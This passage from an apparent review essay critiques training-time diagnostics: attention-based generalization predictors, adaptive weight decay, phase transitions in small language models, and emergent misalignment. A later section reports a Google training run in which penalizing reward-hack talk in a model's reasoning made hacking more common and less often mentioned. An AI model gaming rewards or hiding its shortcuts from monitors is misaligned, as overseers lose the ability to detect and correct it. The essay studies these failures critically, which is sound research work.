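Verma's two diagnostics use the attention patterns that a transformer already computes, and calculating the diagnostics every ten steps adds about 3% to the training time. One is the average similarity between the patterns of heads in the same layer, which is 1 when the patterns are identical. The other is the spread of the heads' entropies. A head has high entropy if it divides its attention evenly among the inputs and low entropy if it concentrates on one.

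The similarity rose from 0.93 to 0.995 around the time networks generalized, then fell to 0.88 while test accuracy stayed high. To test whether such changes could predict a run's outcome, Verma trained a classifier on 998 runs. It used measurements at epoch 1,000, including the two diagnostics, the weight decay, the size of the weights and the current test accuracy, to predict whether a network would generalize and continue to do so. The test set was 50 new runs at weight decays of 0.025 and 0.04, neither of which appeared in the training runs.

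The classifier's AUC was 0.80, meaning that a randomly chosen success had an 80% chance of receiving a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. Verma had set a minimum AUC of 0.85 before looking at the results, and calls the diagnostics "correlational only" because the classifier fell short of it.

Verma does not report hit or false-alarm rates, but we can calculate what they might be if the scores of successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width. A threshold that catches 80% of failures would then also flag 37% of successes. If 20 out of 100 runs were going to fail, a designer who stopped every flagged run would stop 16 of those 20, along with about 29 that would have succeeded.

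The diagnostics may also account for only part of the classifier's performance. The classifier's most important input was weight decay, which is known before training begins, followed by the size of the weights. In the main experiment, networks with a weight decay well above 0.1 typically generalized before epoch 1,000, so for many runs the classifier could identify success from the current test accuracy alone. Comparing it with a classifier that lacked the two diagnostics would show how much they contribute.

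Changing the diagnostic did not change the outcome either. Verma reset two of the eight heads in some networks during training, which reduced the peak spread in entropy. All of these networks still generalized, and their final accuracy was about the same. The spread may reflect how a network divides work among its heads without affecting whether it learns the rule.

### Raising weight decay on a signal

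*Thermodynamic Weight Decay* (Pandey, 2026) uses a signal from attention to adjust weight decay during training. An attention head computes a score for each input, which is used to set how much weight that input gets. Pandey tracks the variance of these scores, C, and calls it a specific heat, after a physical quantity that can peak at a phase transition. If C starts rising after the network has memorized its training data, the method raises weight decay to help the network generalize.

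The first version smooths the change in C from one epoch to the next:

μ(new) = 0.9 × μ(old) + 0.1 × (change in C)

weight decay = 0.1 + κ × max(0, μ − τ).

The threshold τ filters out small fluctuations, and κ sets the strength of the response (this κ is unrelated to Verma's). With κ = 5, weight decay rises from 0.1 to 0.6 when μ exceeds the threshold by 0.1. The rule applies only while training accuracy is at least 99%. An early version without that condition reacted to random changes at epoch 16, and the extra weight decay made the result worse than ordinary training.

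Pandey tested this version on addition modulo 97 with a limit of 4,000 epochs. In the single seed shown, the network with the adaptive rule generalized at epoch 2,802, while the network with a constant weight decay of 0.1 did not generalize within the limit. This is weak evidence because it comes from one seed, and the network with constant decay might have generalized soon after the limit.

A second version needs less tuning. It measures how unusual the latest change in C is, as a number Z of standard deviations above the recent average, and sets

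weight decay = 0.1 + max(0, Z − 2).

Pandey compared ordinary training with two variants over ten seeds. One variant starts collecting statistics only after the network has memorized its data, and the other starts at the first epoch.

| Method | Mean epoch of generalization | Seeds faster than ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Constant weight decay of 0.1 | 4,313 | – |
| Adaptive, statistics from memorization onwards | 4,056 | 8 of 10 |
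| Adaptive, statistics from the start | 4,333 | 5 of 10 |

The better variant saved 6% on average, and two of the ten seeds account for 70% of the total saving. It is unclear whether the improvement is more than chance, since statistical tests gave p-values of 0.049, 0.060 and 0.109. The other variant gave no improvement.

The main weakness is the baseline. Extra weight decay speeds up generalization whether or not a signal triggers it. In Verma's runs on the same task, raising a constant weight decay from 0.1 to 2.0 cut the time to generalize from 1,090 epochs to 83, a far larger gain than 6%. Those networks had more layers and a higher learning rate, so the times are not directly comparable, but Pandey's comparison omits the obvious alternative of a stronger constant weight decay. Pandey acknowledges the need to separate the value of the signal from that of more weight decay. One way would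 be to record the weight decay schedule from one seed and apply it to a network trained from another seed, which would then get the same amount of weight decay at times unrelated to its own signal.

The signal is only a loose guide. In ordinary training, C peaked before generalization in all ten seeds, by 2,400 epochs on average, but the time of the peak had almost no correlation with the time of generalization (−0.10). All ten networks eventually generalized, so they don't test for false alarms. Running the method on Tian and colleagues' symmetric data split would show whether C also peaks in networks that fail to generalize.

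Even if the method worked well, it would only move networks away from memorization, because it does not distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule. Stronger weight decay, which penalizes large weights more, could make a network rely more on a shortcut cue even as validation loss improves.

### Transitions in language models

Language models are harder to map than arithmetic networks because they learn many things at once. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) looked for a transition in a model with 3.6 million weights that learned to write Shakespeare one character at a time. They trained it with five seeds for 600 epochs and varied only the training time. At each checkpoint, they generated text and counted a word as correct if it occurred in the training text.

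Around epochs 230 to 250, the average length of correct words began to rise from about 1.5 characters to 2.5, and the number of different incorrect words peaked and then fell. The researchers interpret these changes as a phase transition, in which the model goes from producing fragments to composing whole words. The training and validation losses showed no corresponding change.

Part of their evidence has a simpler explanation. They divided the text into windows of 21 words, counted the correct words in each, and calculated the variance of the count divided by its mean. A ratio of 1 indicates rare, independent events, and a lower ratio indicates more regular ones. The ratio for correct words fell from about 1 to below 1, while the ratio for incorrect words rose towards 1. But if each word is independently correct with probability p, the ratios are

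1 − p for correct words and p for incorrect words.

As p rises from 5% to 90%, the ratio for correct words falls from 0.95 to 0.10 and the ratio for incorrect words rises from 0.05 to 0.90. So the reversal would occur in any model that gradually makes fewer mistakes, even if its words never became more regular in any other way.

The experiment also used only one size of model, so it cannot show whether the change sharpens with size, as a true transition would. Hong and Hong found the change in completed runs and did not use it to predict anything in a new one. Their measurements indicate when a model starts to form words, but not what rule it follows.

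Emergent misalignment bears more directly on whether a model learns the intended rule. A language model fine-tuned (trained further) on a narrow set of harmful examples can begin to behave badly in unrelated situations. In 2025, Arnold and Lörch proposed order parameters for this change during fine-tuning. Other researchers reported sudden changes in the model's internal representations, which might serve as a warning.

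*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliable such signs are by repeatedly fine-tuning models towards misaligned behaviour and back, tracking their behaviour and the small set of added weights that the fine-tuning changed. The researchers reproduced emergent misalignment, but sudden changes in the added weights did not consistently coincide with misaligned behaviour. The models had also seemed to recover quickly when trained on good examples, but most of this effect disappeared once the researchers controlled for response length. A designer who relied on either sign could have mistaken a change in style or internal structure for a change in the model's tendency to misbehave.

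### When steering spoils the measurement

A measurement that distinguishes a shortcut from the intended rule can stop doing so once training acts on it. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report an example from Google. Training penalized a model for reward hacks, which are shortcuts that earn reward without doing the task as intended, and the penalty accidentally reached the reasoning that the model writes before it answers.

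Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. Over the course of training, words about hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

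Suppose that the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and that the 26% rise applies to their number, so that it took 126 by the end. The shortcuts it did not mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it did mention would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone who tracked only the model's words would have concluded that the penalty was working well, when shortcuts had become more common and harder to detect.

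In a similar run where the model's reasoning was hidden from the system that assigned the penalty, the frequency of words about hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty on the reasoning caused the words to disappear. If Google had drawn a phase diagram with openly discussed shortcuts as the order parameter, the penalty would have appeared to move the model out of the shortcut region.

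### Data and mechanisms that tell the rules apart

Google could detect the problem because it also examined the solutions, which show what the model did and not only what it wrote. More generally, a test that distinguishes a shortcut from the intended rule needs only a few inputs. Suppose a network following the shortcut gets 10% of them right, and one following the intended rule gets 90%. With 20 inputs, the network following the shortcut has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting at least half right. Testing for a known shortcut can therefore take very little compute, even when producing a full phase diagram takes a lot.

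Including a small amount of disambiguating data in training can also help, as it did when the coin moved in 2% of CoinRun levels. Regret-based methods can use even rarer levels, and the designer does not have to know the shortcut in advance.

A small test becomes less reliable when a designer uses it repeatedly to choose settings. Suppose a designer tries 100 settings on a yes-or-no task and scores each on the same 20 inputs. If none of the settings does better than guessing, the chance that at least one gets 16 or more right is still 45%. A system that adjusts training after every check has the same problem, so the designer should keep some disambiguating inputs only for a final test.

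Where such inputs are scarce, interpretability could help by identifying the rule from the network's internal computation. The best evidence comes from small networks, such as the modular addition network of Nanda and colleagues and the composing and symmetric transformers of Zhang and colleagues. In both cases, the researchers used what they already knew about the finished networks' behavior to decide what to look for. Rao and colleagues show how an internal signal can fail without this kind of check. Before relying on such a signal in a new model, a designer would need to confirm on separate runs that it agrees with a disambiguating test, and confirm this again if training has used the signal as a target.
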